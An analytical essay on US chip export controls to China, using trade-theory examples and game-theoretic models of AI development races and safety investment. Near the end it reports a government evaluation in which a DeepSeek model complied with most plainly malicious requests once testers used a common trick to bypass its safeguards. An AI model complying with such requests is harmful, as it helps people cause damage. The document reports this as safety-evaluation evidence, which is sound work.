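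There is better evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers somewhat than that the controls helped them on balance. These developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them and have worked hard to rent them, which would be odd if scarcity had been a net benefit. The controls could plausibly have slowed them by anywhere from a couple of months to most of a year. DeepSeek's attempt to train V5 on Huawei chips in 2027 should narrow that range somewhat by showing how well a leading Chinese developer can do when most of its training compute comes from domestic chips.

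## What trade theory says about restricting chip exports

Trade economists have long known that a country can sometimes profit by exporting less. If it supplies much of the world with some good, it can raise the price by holding back supply. This improves its terms of trade, the price it gets for its exports relative to the price it pays for its imports. The argument is harder to apply to chips because they also have military uses and because China is learning to make its own.

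### Selling fewer chips at a higher price

Suppose Chinese buyers will pay P = 100 − Q per chip for Q American chips, and each chip costs 20 to make, in arbitrary units. If many American firms compete for the business, they push the price down to 20, sell 80 chips and make no profit. If Washington lets only 40 chips leave, the price rises to 60 and the United States makes a profit of 40 on each chip, or 1,600 in total. This is the largest profit it can make, because (80 − Q) × Q peaks at Q = 40. Chinese buyers lose 2,400. The United States gains 1,600 of this, and nobody gets the other 800, because 40 chips that buyers valued above their cost are never made.

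A tax of 40 per exported chip would have the same effect as the quota. So would a large enough share of sales revenue. A seller that gives up 25 per cent of its revenue needs a price of at least 20/0.75, or about 27, to cover its costs, so competing sellers would raise their price to 27 and sell about 73 chips. To push the price to 60, the government would have to take two thirds of revenue, far more than the 15 per cent it asked for on the H20 or the 25 per cent on the H200. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government arranged to collect the H200 fee as an import duty.)

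Nvidia has few competitors, however, and a monopolist would choose the price of 60 without government intervention. If the US government then takes 25 per cent of its revenue, the monopolist sells about 37 chips at a price of about 63. The government collects roughly 580, and the firm's profit falls from 1,600 to about 1,010. Chinese buyers pay only 5 or 6 per cent more, so Nvidia's shareholders pay most of the fee. The real market is probably closer to this case than to perfect competition. A better price is therefore a weak reason for restricting Nvidia's sales, and the case for restriction depends mainly on security.

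### A security cost on every chip

Suppose each American chip in China also causes the United States a security loss worth s. The United States then gains (80 − s − Q) × Q from its sales, and the best quantity is (80 − s)/2, which is 40 chips when s is 0, 20 when s is 40 and none when s is 80. If sellers compete, an export tax of 40 + s/2 produces these quantities. When s is 80, the tax is 80 and the price is 100, at which nobody buys, so the best export tax amounts to a ban when the security loss is 80 or more.

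Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, derive a tax of this kind for dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses. In their two-country model, each government cares about its households' consumption and its military strength relative to its rival's. The best export tax combines the usual terms-of-trade component with a security component that grows with the share of sales that ends up with the foreign military. In their rough illustration, 20 cents of every dollar of American chip exports to China go to the Chinese military, while 10 cents' worth return to American buyers inside imported electronics, which a tax would make more expensive. The importance of the 20 cents depends on how much the government values winning a conflict. They find that a government that can only allow or forbid sales may choose a ban as the second-best option when the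 ideal tax is high.

Estimating s is hard. Alekseev and Lin infer the value of winning from military budgets, by assuming that the last dollar the government spends on defence is worth as much as a dollar left with households. They estimate that winning a potential conflict with China is worth 2.5 times annual US GDP. They warn that this result is sensitive to their assumptions about existing weapons stockpiles. It is also of little use for AI in particular, where the harm might come from a few very capable models rather than from the military's general purchases.

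The example also assumes that every chip does the same harm. If the first 20 chips were harmless and each further chip did 80 worth of harm, the best policy would be to sell 20 chips at 80 each, for a profit of 1,200. A ban would give up that profit without improving security. The November 2026 rule on remote access is similar in that it lets Chinese companies rent compute below a threshold.

### When China can make the chips itself

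Now suppose Chinese factories can make an equally good chip for 70, in whatever quantity buyers want. A ban no longer reduces Chinese use to zero, because buyers purchase 30 domestic chips at 70 each. If the United States instead sells those 30 chips at just under 70, it makes a profit of about 30 × 50, or 1,500, and China uses no more chips than under the ban.

| Security cost per chip | Best US sales without a Chinese chip | US earnings | Best US sales with a Chinese chip at 70 | US earnings |
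|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 at a price of 60 | 1,600 | 40 at a price of 60 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 20 at a price of 80 | 1,200 | 30 at just under 70 | 1,500 |
| 80 | None | 0 | 30 at just under 70 | 1,500 |

(Earnings are shown before subtracting the security cost.) Once s passes 20, a higher security cost does not change the best policy, because the United States cannot push Chinese use below 30 by withholding chips. Alekseev and Lin also conclude, more generally, that the United States should tax its chips less if China can easily replace them with its own.

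But Chinese factories cannot make as many chips as buyers want. Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's. If Chinese factories can make only 10 chips, a ban reduces use to 10, whereas selling at just under 70 keeps it at 30. At s = 80, those 20 fewer chips are worth 1,600 in security, slightly more than the 1,500 in lost earnings, so the ban is again the better policy, as it is whenever s is above 75. Much of the dispute over chip sales is therefore a factual one about how many good chips Chinese factories could supply in the next few years. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about a ban if some of them expect too few Chinese chips to replace the banned ones.

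### Lost sales and the rival's learning

Chip makers learn by doing, so their costs fall as they gain experience. An export ban might speed up that process in China by giving its chip industry more customers. More broadly, scarcity or a high price leads firms to invent a substitute, an effect economists call induced innovation.

We can add a second year to the earlier case with unlimited Chinese supply at 70 and s = 80. Under a ban, Chinese factories make all 30 chips in the first year. If this experience cuts their cost to 40, Chinese buyers will use at least 60 chips in the second year. Even if Washington then allows sales again, it can earn at most 60 × 20, or 1,200. If it had instead sold 30 chips at just under 70 in each year, Chinese factories would have had no customers to gain experience from, and their cost would have stayed at 70. Compared with selling in both years, the ban reduces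 earnings by 1,500 in the first year and 300 in the second. It also adds a security loss of 2,400 in the second year, because 30 more chips are in use.

This is a numerical version of the argument that David Sacks and other supporters of the sales have made. It depends on Chinese buyers being free to choose the cheaper chip. If Beijing reserves 30 customers for domestic chips whatever the Americans offer, American sales take no customers from the Chinese industry. They only put more chips into use, and at s = 80 each sale does more harm than it earns. Beijing's rejection of the H20 suggests that it is willing to do something like this. It might also subsidise its factories until they have learned enough to compete without help.

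China's government has long supported its chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates the country's national semiconductor policy to 2014, eight years before the first of the current controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that favours strong controls, cites this date in calling it a myth that controls only push China to build its own industry. The date shows that Beijing would have tried to build one without the controls, but the industry may not have advanced as fast, because a subsidised chip maker still learns more when large customers use its products.

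Selling chips could also help the Chinese industry learn. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) reports an analogy from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the analogy, if the United States let China buy nuclear submarines, China would copy them as fast as possible and pass the technology to its own shipyards. This fits chip-making machines better than finished chips, because a chip reveals little about the thousands of steps that produced it. CSIS is more cautious in the report itself, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. It discusses China's success in solar panels and electric cars without claiming that controls would have prevented it, and warns against drawing conclusions from such anecdotes.

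Controls on machines also work differently in the example. A ban on finished chips gives customers to factories that can produce at a cost of 70, while a control on machines raises that cost. If the cost rose to 90, Chinese buyers would use only 10 domestic chips under a chip ban, and without the ban the United States could sell them 10 chips at just under 90. A government worried about learning could consistently want tight controls on machines and looser ones on chips.

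### Damaging a rival's industry on purpose

*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) examines whether, security aside, a country can raise its own income by making foreign producers less productive, as export controls on machines do. In the paper's basic model, two countries make many goods using only labour, and buyers get each good from the country that sells it for less.

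If Washington makes foreign chip makers slightly less productive, Americans keep importing the same chips and pay more for them. If it makes them so unproductive that the work moves to the United States, American wages rise relative to foreign wages, and Americans can buy more of everything they still import. But the relocated chips now cost more to make than before. For a small group of goods, the net gain per unit of spending on them is approximately:

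1/[(1 + θ)(1 − Φ)] − ln(home cost / foreign cost)

Here Φ is the share of American spending that goes to imports, and θ is the trade elasticity, or how strongly trade responds to relative costs. The first term is the gain in the terms of trade, and the second is the loss from making the goods in a less efficient place. The first term appears only once production moves, so a partial measure can be worse than doing nothing.

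For chips, Liu and colleagues use a fuller version with trade costs, in which American and foreign chips are imperfect substitutes with an assumed elasticity of substitution of 3.22. They also assume that the United States imports 57 per cent of its chips and that chips make up 0.5 per cent of consumption. With θ = 2, their formula implies that replacing all the imports with American production would raise US income by about 0.2 per cent, while replacing half would lower it by about 0.03 per cent. With θ = 4, replacing them all would raise income by only about 0.02 per cent. Both values of θ are within the range of standard estimates, so the gain from replacing even all the imports could be negligible.

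The current controls also seem unlikely to produce that gain. The model treats the rest of the world as one foreign country, but the controls mainly target China, which has 22 per cent of the global chip market by the paper's figure. Weakening Chinese factories would do little to bring home the work that American companies send to Taiwan and South Korea. The model also leaves out retaliation and learning by doing. Liu and colleagues note that learning would be a further reason for sabotage, since a rival that produces less also learns less.

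### What American suppliers lose

The cost to American suppliers is easier to observe. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had put on its export control lists with firms of similar size in the same industry. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 per cent relative to what the market would have predicted, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell.

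Crosignani and colleagues found that, in the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not make up for the loss by forming more new business relationships at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on the lists, probably because they feared these customers would resell to listed companies. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* suggests that buyers in other countries may avoid American suppliers in case Washington later restricts sales to them too. The listed Chinese companies, meanwhile, found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from non-American ones.

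CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, finds no sign of harm. It sorts 30 leading chip companies by whether they had told investors that the controls affected them. The affected companies spent 68 per cent more on research and development in the two years after the October 2022 controls than in the two years before, while the others spent 27 per cent more. After the US government added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, spending had risen by about 30 per cent in both groups.

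These findings are compatible. A company can lose a customer and some of its market value and still spend more on research because the rest of its business is booming. Schumacher points out that the 2022 controls affected the same companies that gained most from the AI boom, those selling to AI data centres. His comparison therefore can't show how much these companies would have spent on research without the controls. The share-price estimates isolate the effect of the controls more carefully, but they cover many industries, and a fall in share prices measures investors' expected losses rather than the loss to the country.

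A complete break would cost much more. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants controls kept to a minimum, models several degrees of separation from the Chinese market. ITIF estimates that if American chip firms lost all their sales there at once, they would lose about $77 billion in the first year, and the industry's research spending would fall by 24 per cent, or $14 billion. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would pick up about $62 billion of the lost sales, and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and there are far fewer alternatives to American suppliers for advanced AI chips.

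The loss is also smaller when chips are scarce. If Nvidia's manufacturer has no spare capacity and another customer would pay 60 for a chip, the real cost of selling that chip to China is 60, not the production cost of 20. In the example with unlimited Chinese supply, selling 30 chips to China at just under 70 would then earn only about 300 more than selling them elsewhere, compared with a gain of about 1,500 over production cost. The January 2026 rule required Nvidia to certify that enough H200s remained in the United States, which suggests that officials were considering this alternative use.

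### Leverage and China's minerals

Crosignani and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger that export controls may be the best choice for a dominant country even if they destroy some value for its own firms. The argument comes from geoeconomics, the study of how states use trade and finance to exert power. A country that supplies something others cannot easily replace can demand concessions in return for continuing to supply it.

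The example shows how much such a threat is worth. At a price of 60, Chinese buyers use 40 chips and value them at 800 more than they pay. If Washington cut them off and they had to buy domestic chips at 70, this surplus would fall to 450. Avoiding the cut-off is worth 350, so China would not gain from concessions that cost it more than that. If Chinese factories could make the chip for 60, the threat would be worth nothing. China therefore has a reason to invest in its own chips even when American ones are cheaper, and that reason gets stronger the more often Washington uses the threat.

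China has the same kind of power over several minerals. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), it produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, and is the leading producer of germanium. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in power electronics, radio equipment, infrared optics and optical fibre. The minerals are worth far less than the chips China imports, so China could not earn much by raising their price, but factories may have to stop without them.

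China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* reports that gallium prices rose sharply and buyers rushed to find other sources. In December 2024, after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban caused shortages, and Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that some American companies obtained supplies through third countries. China imposed controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and widened its rare earth controls that October.

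After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, China suspended the mineral ban and the October measures for about a year. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the Chinese Commerce Ministry extended the ban's suspension, but only until 27 January 2027. The pause on the additional rare earth controls expires on 10 January, together with the tariff truce. As of December 2026, American companies can therefore buy the minerals, but exporters still need Chinese licences and may not supply the US military. China has also threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule. In a syndicated report on NDTV, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued that Beijing should hold off on reimposing its rare earth controls because reimposing them would end the truce.

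In their simulations of a US–China conflict, Alekseev and Lin find that China's export policy has more effect than America's if the United States acts alone, but much less if all the Western allies take part. Reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. The effect doubles once stockpiles run out, so a mineral ban is likely to hurt less in its first months than later, unless buyers find new sources in the meantime.

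### Why reciprocity works for prices but not for security

Suppose China sells the United States a mineral with the same demand and cost as the chips the United States sells China, and neither country has security concerns. If both restrict their exports to 40, each gains 1,600 as a seller and loses 2,400 as a buyer, so each ends up 800 worse off. This is again a prisoners' dilemma, because neither wants to stop alone and give up its 1,600 while still paying the other's high price.

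In 1999 the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger showed how trade agreements solve this problem through reciprocity, in which each side opens its market by an equivalent amount. If both countries lift their restrictions together, the prices of the chip and the mineral both fall from 60 to 20, so the terms of trade do not change and neither country gains at the other's expense. Both recover the lost 800. In *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century*, Staiger (2021) argues that this theory explains much of the effect of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on which the World Trade Organization (WTO) rests.

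A security cost changes the result. Suppose each exported unit imposes a security cost, s, of 40 on the seller's country. Acting alone, each country would impose a tax of 60 and sell 20 units. The best agreement for both would cut the tax to 40 and no further, because below that level each extra unit does more harm than it is worth to the buyer. The agreement can remove only the 20 that was an attempt to get a better price. With s = 0, it can remove the entire tax of 40. With s = 80, it can remove none of the tax, because all of it reflects harm that would remain even if the other side opened its market completely. In general, the removable part is 40 − s/2.

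More access to Chinese minerals would make Americans richer, but it would not make a chip in a Chinese military computer less dangerous. An agreement could reduce s only through terms on what the buyer does with the chips. The calculation is simplified because it counts each side's security loss but not the other side's military gain. If it included those gains, an exchange of equally useful goods could leave the balance of power unchanged, but there is no agreed measure of how much gallium would offset an H200.

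Even rivals have some room for a trade deal. *Geopolitics and the World Trading System* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2024) finds that cooperation becomes impossible only if a country's rivalry outweighs all concern for its own well-being. Suppose each government subtracts a fraction r of the other's gain from its own. In the example without security costs, lifting both restrictions is then worth 800 × (1 − r) to each, which is positive for any r below 1. *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2026) says that tense periods may require looser versions of reciprocity and of the rule against discriminating between trading partners. This reasoning supports deals on ordinary goods more than deals on advanced chips, where the security cost may be most of the reason for the restriction.

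The GATT generally forbids export bans and quotas, but not export taxes. Article XXI makes an exception for measures that a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, and one clause covers trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. China has challenged the American chip controls at the WTO. According to *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, China argues that chips serve mainly civilian purposes and that the United States wants to preserve its technological lead, while the United States replies that the chips would support China's military modernisation. A chip can serve mainly civilian purposes and still support military modernisation. A ruling would have little practical force, because the WTO's appeals body has had no judges for years and a losing party can block a decision by appealing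 to it.

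## How unequal compute changes the incentive to invest in safety

Part of the harm from each chip, which the trade examples treated as fixed, depends on how carefully developers work. A chip control can change how careful developers are on both sides. An American developer that feels safely ahead might spend longer on testing. A Chinese developer that has fallen behind might stop competing for the lead, or it might skip tests to win it back. Safety work also takes up a larger share of its smaller budget. Without a binding agreement, whether raising a rival's compute cost makes the race safer depends on which of these effects is largest.

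### A secure lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, everyone suffers a disaster.

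A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which is 0 when a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. Call the leader's safety level S.

1. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability S, and the follower can expect (1 − e) × S.
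2. To win, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. It needs a safety level just below S − D, so it can expect almost S − D.
3. The follower therefore leaves the leader alone as long as S − D is no more than (1 − e) × S, which simplifies to S ≤ D/e.
4. The leader wants S to be as high as possible while it still wins, so it chooses S = D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e.

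The probability of disaster is then 1 − D/e:

| Lead (D) | Disaster risk at enmity 0.4 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

If a chip control widens the lead and changes nothing else, the race becomes safer. But a control that doubles both the lead and the enmity between rivals leaves the risk unchanged. Controls could increase enmity because a government that withholds chips gives its rival a reason to worry about what else it would do from a position of strength. Nobody has measured how much the controls have affected enmity, so any estimate of this offsetting effect is a guess.

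A bigger difficulty is that D is the gap between the best team and the second best, whoever that is. For a leading American developer, the second-best team is usually another American developer, since the top American companies are generally closer to one another than to the best Chinese developers. Taken literally, the formula implies that weakening a team in fourth or fifth place does not make the leader more cautious. The argument for a secure lead works better for governments than for companies. Washington could use a lead over China to impose slower, more careful development on all its developers at once, but unless it chose to do so, competition among them would use up the extra time the lead provides. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed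 pool of resources towards speed.

### Luck, secrecy and diffusion

In the basic model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state's probability of winning rises with its performance lead, at a rate that depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when m is 20.

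They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can greatly increase the chance of winning. When luck matters a lot, both sides gain little by cutting safety, so a chip control can remove little danger. Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the Americans and British knew far better what building a bomb would require, and they prioritized speed much more.

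Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with enmity of 1, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Full information is dangerous because two teams that discover they are close will race hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that in less decisive races, full information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. In their example, this happens when m is below about 6, because teams that discover they are far apart relax.

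The American missile programme of the 1950s shows what can happen when a state wrongly thinks it is behind. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Chip controls make this mistake easier, because they push China to get some of its compute from smuggled chips and rented clusters that outsiders can't count. Models are also hard to observe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them.

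The leader's caution also does less to prevent a disaster if the follower can cause one without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each state's precautions then slow only that state, while its rival shares the benefit. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the two states' safety levels count equally, each chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower than when only the winner's counts (unless the race is so calm that both choose complete safety in either case). This version seems closer to AI than the basic one, because a badly tested Chinese model could cause harm even if a better American model came out six months earlier, and vice versa.

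A lead helps with safety only if the leader can give up some of it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower during a period of rapid progress, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower has less compute and begins six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. In this model, unequal compute gives a cautious leader more than seven extra months. The inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they aren't estimates of real national capabilities.

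In the same model, some rules that make the leader safer at home, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, raise the global risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in the period, so the follower can draw level while both have very capable systems. The increase in global risk may be partly due to Gan's assumption that the follower learns only half as much from its safety research as the leader does. The outcome would presumably be less harmful if the follower were equally good at safety.

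*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) questions whether leads last long enough to give the leader time for safety work, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. However, that gap measures the difference in scores rather than the time the follower needs to catch up, which has remained substantial. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) raises a different objection, rating a US government project to win and keep a lead as high-risk for both war and loss of control over AI. This rating is a judgement rather than the output of a model, but it identifies a real gap in the argument, since a leader can use its lead to get even further ahead.

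### The follower's gamble

In the basic model the follower never wins, because the leader adjusts its safety level so that a challenge is not worthwhile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the follower a real chance of winning. Two states learn about a technology over time and choose in each period whether to use it or wait. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster than one that uses a weaker version it understands well. Each state values a disaster at −1, winning at 0 and losing at −e.

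The reasoning is easiest to follow for a state that is certain to lose if it waits. Waiting is then worth −e. If it tries its best available version now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability x. Otherwise it loses as before. The attempt is therefore worth −x − (1 − w − x) × e, which is better than waiting whenever:

e × (w + x) > x

Suppose the chance of disaster, x, is 0.11 and the follower's chance of success, w, is 0.19. If enmity is 0.8, the left side is 0.24 and the follower gambles. If enmity is 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the follower gives up. With enmity at 0.8, a chip control that weakened the follower's technology enough to lower w to 0.02 would reduce the left side to 0.104, and the follower would give up. A milder control that lowered w only to 0.10 would leave the left side at 0.168, so the follower would still gamble, with the same chance of disaster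 and a lower chance of success.

In the full model, where the follower may also catch up by waiting, the outcome again depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt ends the race. Stafford and colleagues find that when this product is high, the race is more dangerous if one state is behind than if the two are level. A follower that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it has less reason to gamble. When the product is lower, the follower waits, and the race is safer with a gap. When it is lower still, both states wait until the technology is safe. They prove these results for certain ranges of disaster risk and for technical progress that is either slow enough or fast enough, and their numerical tests suggest the results hold more widely.

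So an export control has to leave the follower either close enough to compete carefully or too far behind to try. Stafford and colleagues call the dangerous follower "capable but frustrated". A developer about half a year behind, with strong engineers and much less compute than its rivals, could plausibly fit that description, but it is hard to be sure because w and x have no obvious measurable counterparts. The leader may also take risks to finish before a frustrated follower causes a disaster, so it can lose the extra caution that comes from a secure lead even if the lead hasn't shrunk.

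Helping the follower with safety doesn't always reduce the total risk. In one modelled example, with enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful versions of the technology at every stage if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the follower can be content to wait. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 18 to 16 per cent can therefore increase the total risk, because the follower then goes ahead. Larger improvements do not have this drawback once both states would use the technology anyway.

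The gamble depends on the race having an end, after which the loser cannot recover. If AI remains an ordinary commercial competition in which a company can lose one year and recover the next, losing is less harmful and there is less reason to gamble. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as W. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely. Suppose that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a disaster worth 0, and that a follower has a 20 per cent chance of winning if both states hold back. Holding back is then worth 1 − 0.8W to the follower, while racing is worth at most 0.85, even if it guarantees victory. The follower therefore has no reason to race if W is below about 0.19. If W is 0.5, holding back is worth 0.6, and racing is the better choice if it raises the follower's chance of winning above 41 per cent. The leader, with an 80 per cent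 chance of winning, gets 0.9 by holding back, so it has no reason to race. An export control could help here by denying the follower the speed it would need to reach 41 per cent.

The outcome also depends on how dangerous racing is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a finding by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) that two firms can race perpetually when disaster risk is low, but not when it is high. If both governments came to think the danger was severe, the follower might restrain itself however many chips it had. If only the leader thought so, it would be restraining itself while its rival saw no reason to.

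### The safety tax

A safety tax is what safety work takes from the development of capability, in money, compute or time. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, connect it directly to the price of compute. Each player buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A player's share of total performance is its chance of winning. Performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β, and the odds that a player causes no disaster are proportional to:

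(safety compute)^α / (performance)^θ

The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful, so a high θ means a high safety tax. In the base case, either player can cause a disaster that harms both.

If a developer changes both kinds of compute by a factor c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a control cuts a developer's compute from 100 units to 66.5, the figure in the earlier budget example. If θ is 2, the odds improve by about 23 per cent, because the developer now has a weaker system that is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by about 10 per cent. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, the chance of avoiding disaster becomes 83 per cent in the first case and 78 per cent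 in the second. (This assumes that the developer keeps the same split between performance and safety. In the model it can change the split as well.)

Jensen and colleagues find that when two identical players pay the same price for compute, raising that price makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. They also vary one player's price while holding the other's fixed, the case closest to a chip control. Lowering one player's price at first reduces safety unless θ is low. Once the price is low enough, that player becomes so dominant that it can concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. Conversely, raising one player's price improves safety when θ is high and can reduce it when θ is low.

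These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, not from proofs. More importantly, the model doesn't allow any player to leave the race. A follower that would give up under a strict export control has to keep competing, so the model can't capture the main benefit that Stafford and colleagues attribute to a very large gap.

Jensen and colleagues give only partial support to the argument, sometimes made by supporters of controls, that compute should go to whichever side cares more about safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one player thinks safety is far easier than the other does, it is better to subsidise the player who thinks it is harder. With a smaller difference in beliefs, that subsidy often makes things worse. When the players differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less careful player can be the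 better choice, because that player reacts to losing ground by cutting safety, while the more careful one largely keeps its precautions even when behind. By the same logic, a control on the less careful side could make it more reckless.

There is little evidence on the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues mention a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that helpful and harmless language models improve with size at similar rates, which would suggest a modest tax. But teaching a chatbot to decline harmful requests is probably easier than keeping an autonomous system under control, and we may learn little about the second from the first. Abiri argues that good regulation can speed up innovation, in which case the tax might be negative. Much of the research he cites for this is about environmental rules.

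Some safety work can't be scaled down in proportion to the budget, although the calculation above also assumes it can. A test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needs about the same amount of compute whatever the developer's budget. If a safety programme takes 5 units, it uses 5 per cent of the leader's budget of 100 and 7.5 per cent of the follower's budget of 66.5. The leader has 95 units left and the follower has 61.5, so the programme reduces the follower's available compute from 66.5 per cent of the leader's to 64.7 per cent.

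The 5-unit programme puts the follower at a small disadvantage, equal to about four days of progress at the earlier growth rate of thirteenfold a year in effective compute. A fixed programme of 30 units would leave the leader with 70 units and the follower with 36.5, and would set the follower back by a little over a month. The effect is much larger for a small start-up, since a developer with 10 units in total would have to use half of them on the 5-unit programme. A fixed compute requirement therefore explains weak safety work at small companies better than it explains a difference between large Chinese and large American ones.

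The disadvantage disappears if testing costs scale with the size of the model, or if the follower can reuse tests that others have published. Gan treats safety compute as a share of the total rather than a fixed amount, and assumes that a leading developer uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research and 50 per cent for capability research. In this model, half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. Cutting the share from 5 to 2.5 per cent would then slow learning by only about 15 per cent, which suggests, if the model is roughly right, that a lack of interest in safety research harms it more than a shortage of chips does.

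### Safety work in the United States and China

Independent assessments rate Chinese developers below the best American ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, graded eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C or C+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the D range, but so were xAI and Meta. A shortage of compute can't explain those two companies' grades, because they own some of the largest clusters of Nvidia chips in the world. The institute also gives a good deal of credit for published policies, and it has acknowledged that Chinese companies rely less on this kind of self-regulation because the state already regulates them.

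Tests of the models themselves show a wider gap. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 per cent. The evaluator belongs to the government that restricts DeepSeek's chips, so the result calls for some caution, but small differences in method could not explain so large a gap. Even so, it is weak evidence that a compute shortage was the cause. Training a model to refuse such requests takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to build it, so DeepSeek could almost certainly have done more with the chips it had.

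Chinese companies have made safety commitments that look much like the American ones. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and more than a dozen others signed commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance, a body with close links to the government. They promised, among other things, to maintain safety teams and to test their models by attacking them. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a detailed framework for managing severe risks from advanced models. The signatories have published much less than the leading American companies about what they have done to keep their promises, so outsiders can't easily tell whether their safety work is weak or just poorly disclosed.

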